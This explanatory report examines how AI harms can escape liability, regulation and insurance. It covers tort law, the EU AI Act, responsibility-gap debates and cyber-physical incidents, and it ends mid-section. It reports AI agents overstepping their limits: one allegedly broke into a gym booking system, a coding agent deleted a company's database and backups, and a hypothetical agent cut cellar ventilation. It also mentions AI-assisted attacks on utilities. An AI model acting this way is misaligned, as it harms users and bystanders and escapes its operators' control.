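# When AI harms fall between the categories that institutions use to assign responsibility

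## What does it mean for an AI harm to have no one answerable?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or loses their money, the company that made the system, the business that used it, or an insurer of one of them usually has to answer for it. Which one depends on how officials, judges and insurers classify the event. A health regulator asks whether the software is a medical device, because its device rules apply to nothing else. A judge asks whether what failed is a product, since the rules for products differ from those for services. The parties to a contract check whether the failure falls under a promise one of them made, and an insurer checks whether the policy covers that kind of loss. If every answer is no, the person harmed may find that nobody has to do anything about it. Such a harm comes from an orphaned risk, which is a risk that no one has an effective duty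 to prevent, investigate or pay for because it fits no institution's category.

Institutions sorted responsibility this way long before AI. A phone company is not liable for what its callers say because it only transmits their words, while a newspaper is liable for defamation because it chooses what to print. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) places a German ruling from June 2026 in this history. The court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search service and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. It treated the summaries as Google's own expression, which puts Google in the same category as the newspaper.

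*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports a proposal by three Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, to sort AI systems by how much risk they carry and by whether some person or organisation can answer for them. The proposal borrows from medieval English law, which dealt with a dangerous dog through its owner. Wolves had no owner, so people set out to get rid of them. According to The Next Web, courts have yet to settle whether an AI model is a product, a service or something new.

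### Agents and the people around them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or operating equipment, with little human direction. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of someone asking an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent picks a destination, looks for rooms within the budget, buys flights through a web browser and downloads the boarding passes, whereas a simple chatbot would only make suggestions.

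If the agent books the wrong week, the traveller cannot sue it. An AI system has no legal personality, the status that lets a human being or a company make contracts and appear in court, so the traveller has to sue a person or a company instead. The usual candidates are the developer, which builds the model or system, the deployer, which puts it to work, and the user, who gives it a task. Srinivasan (2026) describes this chain as the one assumed in current thinking about liability, and points to a California statute, AB 316, that has written it into law since January 2026. Under the statute, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may no longer plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the injured person still has to give the court a legal reason why this defendant should pay.

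Real supply chains often involve more companies. The Law Commission imagines a healthcare provider that orders a diagnostic system from a contractor. The contractor adapts a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other firms build on), a specialist firm prepares the data, and a software company writes the program around the model. The provider very likely owes its patients a duty of care, but it is much less clear whether the data firm or the maker of the foundation model does.

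Small cases raise the same problem. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian incident in which a user wanted a place in a full fitness class. The user's AI agent allegedly broke into the gym's booking system and took someone else's place. That person could try to hold responsible the user, the company that offered the agent, the maker of its underlying model, or perhaps the cloud provider that ran the model.

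### The legal grounds for making someone pay

Liability here mainly means a legal duty to pay for harm. Outside contracts, this duty comes mostly from tort law, which deals with wrongs between private parties.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The textbook chapter *Negligence Torts* gives the example of a house painter who drops a bucket of paint on the homeowner's car. The homeowner has to show that the painter owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and damaged the car as a result. If the bucket had landed on the painter's own car, the homeowner would have had no claim, even though the painter would have been just as careless.

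Strict liability does not depend on proof of carelessness. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a visitor, however good the fence was. Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, is often strict. If a new kettle gives its owner an electric shock, the owner does not have to find out who made a mistake at the factory. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, the owner generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the kettle, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts have given for this rule is that a business is often better able to bear the loss.

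Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that somebody else commits. If an employee on company business carelessly crashes a company car, the employer may have to pay the people in the other car. The Congressional Research Service notes that this liability ordinarily covers only what employees do as part of their job, so the employer would not ordinarily have to pay for a crash on a private weekend trip.

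Malpractice is negligence by a professional, judged by what a competent member of the same profession would do. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient cannot defend the mistake by arguing that an ordinary person would have done worse.

All of these grounds predate AI, and lawyers have begun to work out which of them still apply. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technology, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), which deals with harm that no one set out to cause. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, by Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafters, summarises the results. A careless user of AI is likely to be liable in negligence for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of an application with one narrow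 purpose. The developer of a foundation model is mostly not liable for harm from a use it could not foresee. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person, but an employer is vicariously liable for an employee who misuses one. Professionals can be negligent by relying on an unsuitable AI tool or by failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have.

Strict product liability has the oddest boundary. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 it reaches AI inside a physical object, such as a robot, and probably does not reach AI that is purely software. (A European Union directive due to take effect in December 2026 makes it easier to claim for defective commercial AI software, as Axios reports.)

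The Law Commission gives an example in which a family's claim may depend on this boundary. A household robot injures an infant while cleaning. The makers had tested it exhaustively and followed every standard, and no one can discover why it happened. The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the injury, but the Law Commission thinks this argument is weak, since even a very unlikely harm can be foreseeable when a robot moves around the same rooms as a baby. A negligence claim would still fail if the makers took all reasonable precautions, because they would not have been careless. The family may still have a claim under the 1987 Act if they can show the robot was defective, because a robot is a tangible thing.

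### Two lines that an agent can cross

The boundary between robots and pure software is part of a wider division between digital faults and physical damage. Data-protection authorities and cyber insurers mostly deal with leaked records, locked files and stolen money. Workplace inspectors and property insurers deal with burns, crashes and floods, and they hire different experts. American negligence law draws a similar line. A legal analysis in Lawfare describes a general duty, which applies where no specific rule does, to avoid harming other people's bodies and property. It protects everyone whom an activity foreseeably puts at risk, but the duties for other kinds of injury, such as emotional harm, are more limited. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the general duty to economic and emotional injury where a foundation model behaves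 much as a serious human wrongdoer would. The English drafters, by contrast, consider the negligence analysis essentially the same for physical and economic loss, according to *Can AI be sued*, a note on their draft by the law firm Bristows.

Institutions also distinguish between tools and licensed professionals. The maker of a spirit level answers for defects, and the user answers for misuse. A surveyor can lose a licence, is subject to complaints to a professional body, and usually has an insurer. Bristows notes that AI is often treated as a tool even when it gives advice. New York City offered business owners a chatbot called MyCity to guide them through local rules. Farrar recounts that it told them they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. A lawyer who gave that advice would face a malpractice claim, but MyCity had no licence, and nobody at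 City Hall had written its answers.

An AI agent that gives advice and then carries it out can cross the lines between advice and action and between digital and physical harm within a minute. Suppose a small brewery uses extractor fans to keep carbon dioxide from fermenting beer from building up in its cellar. The manager asks an AI agent, which the brewery rents by the month, to cut the electricity bill. The agent reports that the fans can safely run at half speed overnight, and changes the setting. Early the next morning, a cellar worker faints in the bad air and breaks a hip. The agent gave the sort of opinion a ventilation engineer gives, but no engineer was involved. Nobody broke into the software, no data leaked, and the fans work properly.

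### Three duties

Who answers for the broken hip depends on which duty we mean. The duties to prevent a harm, investigate it and pay for it often fall to different people.

The brewery has the duty to prevent the harm. An employer must provide a safe system of work, and in English law that duty is "non-delegable", so the employer still answers for it after handing the work to a supplier. The brewery also has the duty to pay, so the worker gets compensation. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that the final UKJT statement treats such an employer as likely to be liable when AI causes the harm, even if the employer was not careless in allowing the AI to be used.

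The agent's part in the harm may go uninvestigated. Suppose that the workplace inspectors in this country have powers over machinery only, and that the agent's records sit with a developer abroad, which deletes them after thirty days. The inspectors test the fans and find nothing wrong. The data-protection authority has no breach to look into. The brewery's insurer owes the same sum whatever the explanation, and settles. No one has to find out why the agent halved the fan speed, and four hundred other breweries keep renting the agent. The risk is then an orphan with respect to investigation, although someone had a duty to prevent the harm and someone paid for it.

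If the victim is a delivery driver from another firm, the brewery is not the driver's employer, so the driver has to prove that somebody was careless. The manager had tested the agent for months and followed the instructions, and the company behind the underlying model had no particular reason to think about beer cellars. If a court accepts both defences, the only claim left is strict product liability. In England that claim probably fails because the agent is pure software, which would fall outside the legal category of products, and no one would then owe the driver compensation. If the same program had come built into the fans, the driver could have claimed against their producer by proving a defect, without having to prove carelessness.

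The Law Commission calls a case like the driver's a "liability gap", where no person or company is liable for what an AI system does. Orphaned risk is broader, since it also includes harms that no one had to prevent or has to investigate. It also covers cases where someone has a duty but can't meet it, such as when a bankrupt developer owes the driver compensation it can't pay. The Law Commission warns that legal uncertainty can make insurance hard to get, and that injured people may then receive no help or have to be helped at public expense.

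Losing one duty tends to weaken the others. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) states the standard view that liability is meant both to compensate the injured and to give those who build and run agents a reason to be careful. A developer that will never have to pay compensation therefore has less reason to prevent harm.

A risk is orphaned only when every party that might be liable has a good defence, and many hard cases don't meet that condition. If the brewery, the developer and the firm that installed the agent were all careless, the driver faces three defendants who blame one another, and perhaps years of argument, but each defendant had a duty. English courts can also relax what the driver must prove. Mishcon de Reya describes the principle of "material contribution", under which it may be enough that a careless party contributed materially to a single harm, even if no one party's share was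 necessary or sufficient to cause it. Contracts among the three firms may then change how much each of them pays, but this matters very little to the driver.

Moral blame is also a separate matter. The keeper of the tiger has to pay even without having done anything blameworthy on the day, and a person can behave badly without owing anyone compensation. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace some of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at every step. Moral philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral law, which no current AI system can do. Explaining an accident by the system's autonomy therefore sounds like blaming the system, and draws attention away from the people who set its permissions and chose to deploy it. Philosophers also disagree about whether machines create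 "responsibility gaps" in which no one deserves blame, but resolving that question would not change the driver's bills.

### How well existing law fits

No one yet knows how many AI harms will end like the driver's. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it uncertain whether existing liability frameworks can deal adequately with harms from AI. It is difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk, and partly because researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output. Responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. Agents that work with less human oversight add to the uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues also argue that companies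 have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Lawyers have taken firmer positions, on both sides. The UKJT concluded that English law can largely cope without a special regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) likewise finds AI less disruptive to traditional law than people assume. By contrast, Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for how their systems behave. According to Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026), essential gaps remain, above all for model developers.

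The two camps are closer than they sound. By Whittaker's account, the UKJT leaves the position of foundation model developers unsettled, counts highly autonomous systems among the hardest cases, and accepts that the exclusion of pure software may need legislation. Its confidence also concerns private claims for compensation, so it has little bearing on whether anyone must investigate. In the United States, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. Injured people would then have to prove carelessness while the norms of careful AI development are still forming. Very few AI liability cases have reached the courts, and for now both camps are mostly predicting what judges will do.

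## How do separate rules leave a harm uncovered, and does it matter?

The driver injured at the brewery may get no compensation, although no legislature decided that such people should go without it. Each rule that blocks the driver's claim has a sensible purpose, and the problem comes from how the rules interact or from gaps between them.

### How the gaps form

Sometimes two sets of rules each exclude a harm because their drafters assume the other covers it. Suppose a city's lift inspectors leave control software to the national cybersecurity agency, but the agency deals only with deliberate attacks. If a faulty update makes a lift door close on a passenger's hand, neither office has to investigate. Insurers' exclusions can leave a similar gap between two policies. Nobody has much reason to compare the two texts until someone files a claim.

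A harm can also fall just short of a reporting threshold. If operators must report only failures that put someone in hospital overnight, they need not report a failure if the injured worker goes home the same evening. Regulators need thresholds because they could not read a report on every minor injury. But they usually set them with separate accidents in mind, and copies of one AI agent can make the same mistake in many places. If that mistake made a cellar worker faint at each of four hundred breweries, and none of the workers stayed in hospital overnight, operators would not have to report any of the cases.

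Classifying products by intended use causes a different problem. The maker has to declare a purpose before anyone knows how customers will use the product, and an agent can do many things. For example, a firm might sell an agent for planning staff rotas, and a care home might then let it change when residents get their medicine.

Responsibility can also be divided among so many parties that nobody holds enough of it. A town might refuse a widow's heating grant because one agency misspelled her name, a contractor merged two files, and a model then flagged her as a duplicate. None of the three steps was very bad, and the whole error was not visible from any one of them. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996).

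Dan Davies describes a related problem in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An "accountability sink" is an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that cuts people off from whoever made the decisions that affect them. For example, a hotel receptionist can't give a refund because the booking software has no button for it. Only one person may have made that decision, so this need not be a case of many hands. But the guest can't reach that person, and complaints never get to anybody who could change the software. An AI agent that answers a company's complaints line could cut customers off in the same way, and do it very efficiently.

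Finally, a court may know who is liable but be unable to find them, or find that they have no money. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there is no owner left to sue. They point to an old solution in maritime law. Shipowners are often far away or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay a claim. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating funds or shut down its software. The analogy is limited because a ship is worth money and must eventually dock, while an agent may own very little and someone may have copied it elsewhere.

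### Why the EU's AI Act fits agents poorly

Several of these mechanisms appear together in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act sorts AI systems into tiers of risk, largely by intended use. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well this scheme suits agents. Most agents outside the Act's research exemption meet its definition of an AI system, but most of the substantive duties apply only to the "high-risk" tier.

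A system falls in the high-risk tier if it is a product that certain EU safety laws already regulate, or if its maker intends it as a safety component of one. It also does so if its maker intends it for one of eight areas of use, such as education or the administration of justice. An agent sold to cut electricity bills would probably meet neither condition, even if it ended up controlling the air in a beer cellar. Legislators have also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

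Gardhouse and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a developer can keep an agent out of the high-risk tier just by describing its purpose narrowly. Draft guidelines that the European Commission issued in May 2026 would make this harder. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless the developer explicitly excluded high-risk uses in all relevant documents, including instructions and contracts. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

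Some uses are still hard to classify. In 2023, when the Act was a draft, experts reviewed 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of them. Agents raise further questions. If a company uses one to train employees on the job, it is unclear whether the company counts as a vocational training institution. A legal agent that reads leases might do something close to evaluating evidence for a court if it is used during a lawsuit.

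Better definitions would not solve the whole problem, because an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions it has. A company that gives its calendar agent access to the firm's bank account makes the agent much more dangerous, perhaps without changing its declared purpose, but the legal duties stay the same.

The Act covers some changes made after sale. A customer who alters a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the developer's duties, and the original developer has to provide technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing. But the original developer doesn't have to provide any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The customer could then have all of a developer's duties with very little of the knowledge needed to carry them out.

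The companies that make an agent's tools may have no duties of their own under the Act, because they develop neither the general-purpose model nor the finished system. Gardhouse and colleagues call this perhaps the thorniest version of the many-hands problem. For high-risk systems, the Act relies mainly on contracts to get developers the information they need from toolmakers, and it is unclear whether contracts can do this well enough.

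The duty to investigate also has gaps. Developers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents when a causal link to the system can be established, which is difficult if a model, an outside tool and a customer's settings together caused the harm. They must then investigate, but no specific rule requires them to report their findings. A voluntary code includes further commitments for companies that develop the most capable models. National authorities generally supervise high-risk systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If one firm builds an agent on another firm's model, an accident with that agent may therefore concern both regulators.

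These authorities also have to recruit people who can do the work. The AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units that also had many other tasks. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had 30 people working almost entirely on the risks of agents. It offered technical staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical roles at the AI Office.

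As for payment, an injured person cannot sue under the AI Act and has to find a claim in some other law.

California and New York instead attach duties to large developers, whatever purpose they declare for their products. This avoids the problem of intended use, but a small company with a very capable agent may fall below the size threshold. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act applies to agents in principle but fits them badly in practice. They rely mostly on reading the law, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet and there is no record of how regulators will use them. A harm that the Act misses may also fall under employment law or product liability, so the bad fit doesn't by itself leave a risk uncovered.

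### What a gap does to incentives

Herbosch points out that tort law by default leaves losses with whoever suffers them, which gives a firm little reason to prevent harm to others. A firm that must pay for the whole harm has reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In most of the interesting cases, the firm pays for only part of the harm.

Suppose a company runs AI agents in its warehouses, and every year there is a 5% chance of an accident that causes $10 million in losses. A monitoring system costing $200,000 a year would cut the chance to 2%. The system is worth buying because it would reduce the expected annual loss from $500,000 to $200,000, saving $100,000 more than it costs.

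But if the company bears only half of any loss, the system saves it $150,000, so it declines. By declining, it saves itself $50,000 a year on average and costs everyone else $150,000. A company that bears a share *s* of the loss buys the system only if *s* × $300,000 is more than $200,000, so *s* has to be more than two thirds.

A company may bear only half of a $10 million loss because the law makes it liable for only half, or because it is liable for all of it but has only $5 million. It can't lose more than it has, so it makes the same calculation in both cases.

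If the law divides the loss equally between the warehouse company and the agent's developer, and both can pay, the victims get full compensation. But neither firm will buy the monitoring system alone, because each would save only $150,000. They could split the cost at $100,000 each and both come out $50,000 ahead. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely and without cost will reach such deals no matter which of them is liable. Herbosch doubts that this works well here, because experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem and an unpredictable AI system makes it hard for either firm to know what risk it is bargaining over. The firms may therefore fail to prevent harm even when every victim is compensated.

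The calculation changes if a court would find the company negligent without the system but not liable with it. Buying the system then removes all of the company's expected liability. For a company that bears half the loss, that is half of $500,000, or $250,000, which is more than the system costs. But the company has this incentive only if someone can show after an accident that the system was missing and would probably have prevented it. If nobody has to investigate, the victims may never learn that such a system existed. And when the company does buy the system, the victims bear the remaining 2% risk.

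Firms should not necessarily bear every loss they cause. A very safe self-driving car, for example, benefits cyclists and other drivers who pay its developer nothing. If the developer pays for all the accidents but receives only part of the benefit, it may build fewer cars than would be good for everyone. Herbosch suggests insurance schemes or subsidies for such cases, so that the people who benefit share the cost.

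### Do responsibility gaps exist?

Philosophers were arguing about responsibility gaps long before companies sold AI agents. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice. A machine's manual gives its operator this control by describing what the machine will do. Even a simple product like a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns the house down is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

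A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the lift would do. The mistake was not necessarily a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning.

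Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that this picture is too narrow, and distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame for a harm, as when a self-driving car crashes in a way that no individual could have predicted or prevented.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their own decisions to others. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for the diagnosis.
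- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain a decision to citizens, perhaps because a private contractor built the system behind it.
- **Active responsibility:** people who design or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Learning machines are only one cause of culpability gaps. Large bureaucracies produced them without any AI, because many people contributed to the same outcome. The list also shows why a dispute about blame can matter to the three duties. Engineers who don't see harm as their concern are less likely to prevent it, and a decision that nobody can explain is hard to investigate. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that victims are less likely to receive compensation when nobody is culpable, though that depends on whether the law requires fault.

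In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman separates philosophers who doubt that gaps exist from those who accept that they do but are not very worried. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who belong to the second group, compare AI to bridges. A bridge occasionally collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this if engineers made the risk as low as they could and no one had to bear an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge. Whether anyone can set a similar standard for AI is the point in dispute.

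Others deny the gap altogether. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is having too many responsible people. He uses Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling to shrug and drive on. The parents are entitled to an account of what happened and an assurance that the driver took care. According to Kiener, people owe such an answer whenever they cause a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did everything right.

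If the lorry drives itself, the people who might be responsible include software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and the user. Kiener admits that the argument is not conclusive and that most philosophers do not recognise responsibility of this kind. A tester's role in causing the accident is also less obvious than a driver's. The parents may still struggle to get an answer even if thirty people owe them one.

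### Blame and payment

Much of this disagreement does not directly concern money. Kiener's driver may owe the parents an explanation without owing them compensation, and Kiener explicitly separates this duty from legal strict liability. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the debate to a much older one about what place "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, should have in a theory of responsibility. A court can order compensation without settling that older debate.

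Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the two questions look like one. But strict liability can make a manufacturer pay when nobody is to blame, and Matthias himself notes that taxes and insurance already spread the cost of blameless accidents. Nor does compensation settle everything, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that it does "legal solutionism". A lift company that promptly pays every stranded executive but never asks why its lifts strand people has closed only the gap in payment.

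Herbosch is concerned with compensation, and disputes the view of many legal scholars that AI is too unpredictable and opaque for existing tort law. Herbosch argues that in American negligence law only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and developers can usually foresee that. Someone who builds lifts that learn can foresee that people will sometimes be stuck waiting, even if no one can predict when. Victims also only have to show that the defendant's negligence more likely than not caused their harm. Some courts even compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery when nobody can show that better treatment would have saved them.

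Herbosch therefore wants targeted refinements. Courts or legislators could extend the medical approach to other harms from AI, or require developers and deployers to disprove causation. They could also treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a developer is liable even if it was careful.

Herbosch concedes that the deficit these refinements address is real. Under current American law, the errors of a well-made but imperfect AI system usually count as design defects, and courts judge those by whether the design was reasonable. Product liability does not cover purely economic losses. If the developer acted reasonably and no one else is liable, the victim bears the entire cost. Herbosch would prefer strict liability for developers, except where a deployer made an informed and voluntary choice to take the risk or where much of the benefit goes to the public, which should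 then share the cost. Herbosch thinks the ordinary concepts of tort law can handle AI, but agrees with Matthias that a careful developer may owe nothing to the person its system has harmed.

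## Who pays when a digital fault does physical damage?

The brewery accident is a cyber-physical incident, in which a software fault or attack injures people or damages things. Most cases on public record are attacks. In December 2014, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security reported that hackers had caused "massive damage to plant" at a steel mill, according to PBS's *Cyber Attack on German Steel Mill Leads to 'Massive' Real World Damage*. The hackers used fraudulent emails to get into the mill's office network, and from there they reached the systems that ran the plant. Components began to fail, and the operators could not shut down a blast furnace in a controlled way. It was the second confirmed case of a purely digital attack that destroyed equipment, after Stuxnet, software that the United States and Israel used against control systems in Iran.

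Very little else is public. *German Steel Mill Cyber Attack* (Lee, Assante and Conway, 2014), a study for the training organisation SANS, rated the account as probably true because the BSI had a record of accurate reporting, though no one else had confirmed the attack. The BSI did not explain how the hackers got from the office network to the plant and never named the mill. The German government never disclosed the extent of the damage, as De Tomas Colatin notes in *Steel mill in Germany (2014)*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the owner or an insurer paid for the furnace.

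Lee and colleagues infer that the mill's own staff contacted the BSI, though the law probably did not require them to. Germany had no general requirement for operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents until 2015, and that requirement did not cover steelmaking. German employers must also report a workplace accident that kills someone or keeps them off work for more than three days, but this attack apparently hurt nobody. The study contrasts the attack with a 2001 blast furnace explosion in Port Talbot, Wales, which killed workers and did not involve hacking. The British workplace regulator published a report on that accident with drawings of the furnace and lessons for other plants.

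American rules have a similar division. Employers must tell the workplace safety regulator about a worker's death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours, whether the cause is a faulty ladder or faulty software. This rule doesn't apply if a furnace melts with nobody near it. A separate 2022 Act directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. The Act counts something as an incident only if it endangers information or a computer system "without lawful authority". That definition fits hacking well, but it fits the actions of the brewery's agent poorly, because the manager had given the agent permission to change the fan speed.

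### Recent incidents with AI in them

Attackers have begun to use AI against industrial plants. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes a break-in at a Mexican water and drainage utility that was part of a wider attack on government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The attackers used commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI for much of the work. They got into the office systems but only attempted to reach the plant's controls, according to the OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). AI agents went further in a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen, where they met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment, as Townsend reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026).

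A wave of attacks on American water utilities in July 2026 had physical effects, but AI's part in it is unclear. CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). The attackers changed the addresses and passwords of small industrial computers that monitor or control equipment such as pumps. A July alert from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), lists loss of pressure and flooding among the results, though CISA saw no significant disruption. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) links the attacks to an official warning about AI-generated hacking scripts. But that warning, from NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, concerned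 reconnaissance on Siemens controllers, while the July alert concerned Rockwell controllers and did not mention AI.

These attacks also show how weak the duty to prevent harm can be. The EPA had tried to make water utilities take basic cybersecurity measures, but according to Axios, the agency withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court. After the attacks, the utilities' trade association asked Congress to help pay for better security (AWWA, 2026). The July alert contains only a voluntary request for victims to contact the FBI.

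A determined investigator can learn a lot from such an attack. In December 2025 hackers attacked Poland's energy sector, permanently damaging some control devices but causing no power cuts, according to SecurityWeek. Poland's computer emergency team then spent more than three months investigating a second target, a plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes a route into the plant, through a private mobile network, that nobody had seen attackers use before. Operators in other countries have the same weak configuration and can now fix it.

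The best recent example of a machine doing damage with no attacker involved comes from aviation. On 1 October 2025, an Amazon delivery drone flew into the boom of a crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The operator stopped work to find out what had happened, and a second drone then hit the crane, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. Both drones caught fire, but no one was seriously injured, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Delivery Drones Crash Into a Crane in Arizona, Feds Investigating*.

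The federal aviation regulator and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) both started to investigate within a day, according to Reuters' *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (2025). The NTSB looks for the causes of accidents and makes safety recommendations, and it doesn't need to decide whether a crash is digital or physical before it starts work. It had already examined two crashes of the same model in December 2024. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) explains that a software update had made the drones' sensors more likely to mistake rain for the ground. The drones in effect registered a landing and switched off their propellers more than 200 feet up. Amazon presumably bore the cost of its own drones, but who paid for any damage to the crane is not public.

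An AI agent like the brewery's caused a serious but purely digital loss in April 2026. The coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes rental management software. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). An expert quoted by Security Magazine thought the company was lucky that the damage was limited to car rental records, since a similar mistake in a building's control system might lock people inside and overheat them. That scenario is speculative, but many businesses would struggle to say which of their insurers would cover the harm.

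### How insurers divide the loss

A medium-sized business often has at least four insurance policies. Property insurance covers damage to its own buildings, machines and stock, and often the income it loses while it repairs them. General liability insurance covers other people's claims for injury or property damage. Cyber insurance mostly covers financial losses, such as the cost of restoring data or the income lost while hackers keep its computers offline. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers clients' claims over bad advice or service.

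Cyber, property and general liability policies may all fail to cover a cyber-physical incident. Business Insurance's *Cyber threats prompt shift in property cover* explains that cyber policies typically exclude injury and property damage because insurers designed them for financial losses. Many property policies exclude damage with a cyber cause, or cap cover for it at a much lower amount than for other damage. General liability policies may contain such exclusions too.

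Property insurance exclusions can apply to much more than hacking. LMA 5400, a standard clause from the London insurance market, excludes loss from a malicious "cyber act" and from a "cyber incident", which includes an error in operating a computer system. The clause restores some cover if the error leads to a fire or an explosion, unless an attack caused it. If a mistaken command overheats a motor and the building burns down, the insurer pays for the building, but it pays nothing if the motor just seizes up.

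This arrangement exists partly because few cyberattacks have caused physical damage, so insurers of either kind have little data for estimating a price. Property insurers can also cover larger losses than cyber insurers can. Scott Bailey, an underwriter at the insurer CFC, gave Business Insurance the example of a cyberattack that blows up an energy plant insured for $1.5 billion. Cyber insurers probably would not cover the whole loss between them. Property insurers easily could, but not enough of them want to.

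A business can often buy insurance for this kind of damage. The property insurer FM covers physical damage from cyberattacks up to the policy limit, and Beazley offers large multinational companies up to $100 million of this cover as an add-on to cyber insurance. A broker told Business Insurance that adding the cover is relatively inexpensive in London. Bailey cautioned that insurers don't offer a product for every size of business in every industry, so a brewery with thirty employees may have fewer options than an oil company.

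### NotPetya and the end of unstated cover

For years, many property and liability policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded losses with a cyber cause, and insurers collected no premium for them. The industry calls this "silent cyber". It became expensive in June 2017, when the malicious software NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world.

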